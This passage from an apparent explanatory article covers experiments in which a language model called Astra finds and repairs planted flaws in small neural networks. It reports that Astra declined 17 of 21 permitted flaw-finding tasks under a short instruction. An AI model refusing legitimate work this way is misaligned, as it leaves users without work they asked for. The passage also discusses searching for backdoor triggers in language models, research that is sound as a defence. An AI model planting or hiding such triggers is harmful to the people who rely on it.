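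A second test is closer to looking for a hidden flaw. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network underestimated their risk of death. Astra, using a calculator, found this group in all six runs, three with access to the weights and three without. An ordinary search program found nearly the same group in under a second, but the researchers already knew what kind of group to look for when they designed it.

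When told only to answer the request, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a flaw, often arguing that the question had no unique answer. When a longer instruction told it to choose sensible assumptions and give a best estimate, it declined none. Astra still did worst at repair, the only task that can't be done without the weights. A simple script did slightly better than Astra's best attempt with a calculator.

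These results probably don't carry over to backdoors. The clinical networks have at most 20 inputs and respond smoothly to them, so a few thousand well-chosen queries can reveal most of what they do. A backdoored language model may behave normally on every input without the trigger. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary allows about 2 quadrillion three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take 67 years. The weights should be much more useful for that kind of search, but Liu and Yang didn't test it.

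### From test networks to popular models

Most of these networks are far smaller than the open models people use. The table compares them with Llama-3.1-8B, which is itself a fairly small model.

| Network | Parameters | Access to the weights | Llama-3.1-8B is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Oracles' test models | About 2,000 | Direct input | 4 million times |
| Kundu's Atari players | 13,586 | Text | 591,000 times |
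| Largest clinical network | 38,401 | Calculator | 209,000 times |
| Image classifiers | About 125,000 | Text | 64,000 times |
| Astra's car driver | 171,664 | Text | 47,000 times |
| Kundu's text models | 7.1 million | Code | 1,100 times |
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | Code | 30 times |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 752 million | Code and practice runs | 11 times |

The car-driving network is the largest here whose weights a language model read as text. In Kundu's most compact format for the Atari networks, each weight took about 2.6 tokens. At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B would take about 21 billion tokens, far too many for a single prompt. Those tokens would cost about $84,000 at the price Kundu paid for input.

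Code makes it practical to check larger models, because a language model can use it to calculate summaries and then look at only a few of the numbers. Kundu's experiment on Qwen and Gemma cost $8.48 in Claude fees, not counting the graphics processor that ran the models. But Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that even the models Astra repaired are thousands of times smaller than Astra. It also quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks Astra's ability probably comes from training on earlier experiments by people. If so, language models may do worse at finding behaviours that researchers haven't studied. The fault in Qwen was already known, because its developers had warned about the loops.
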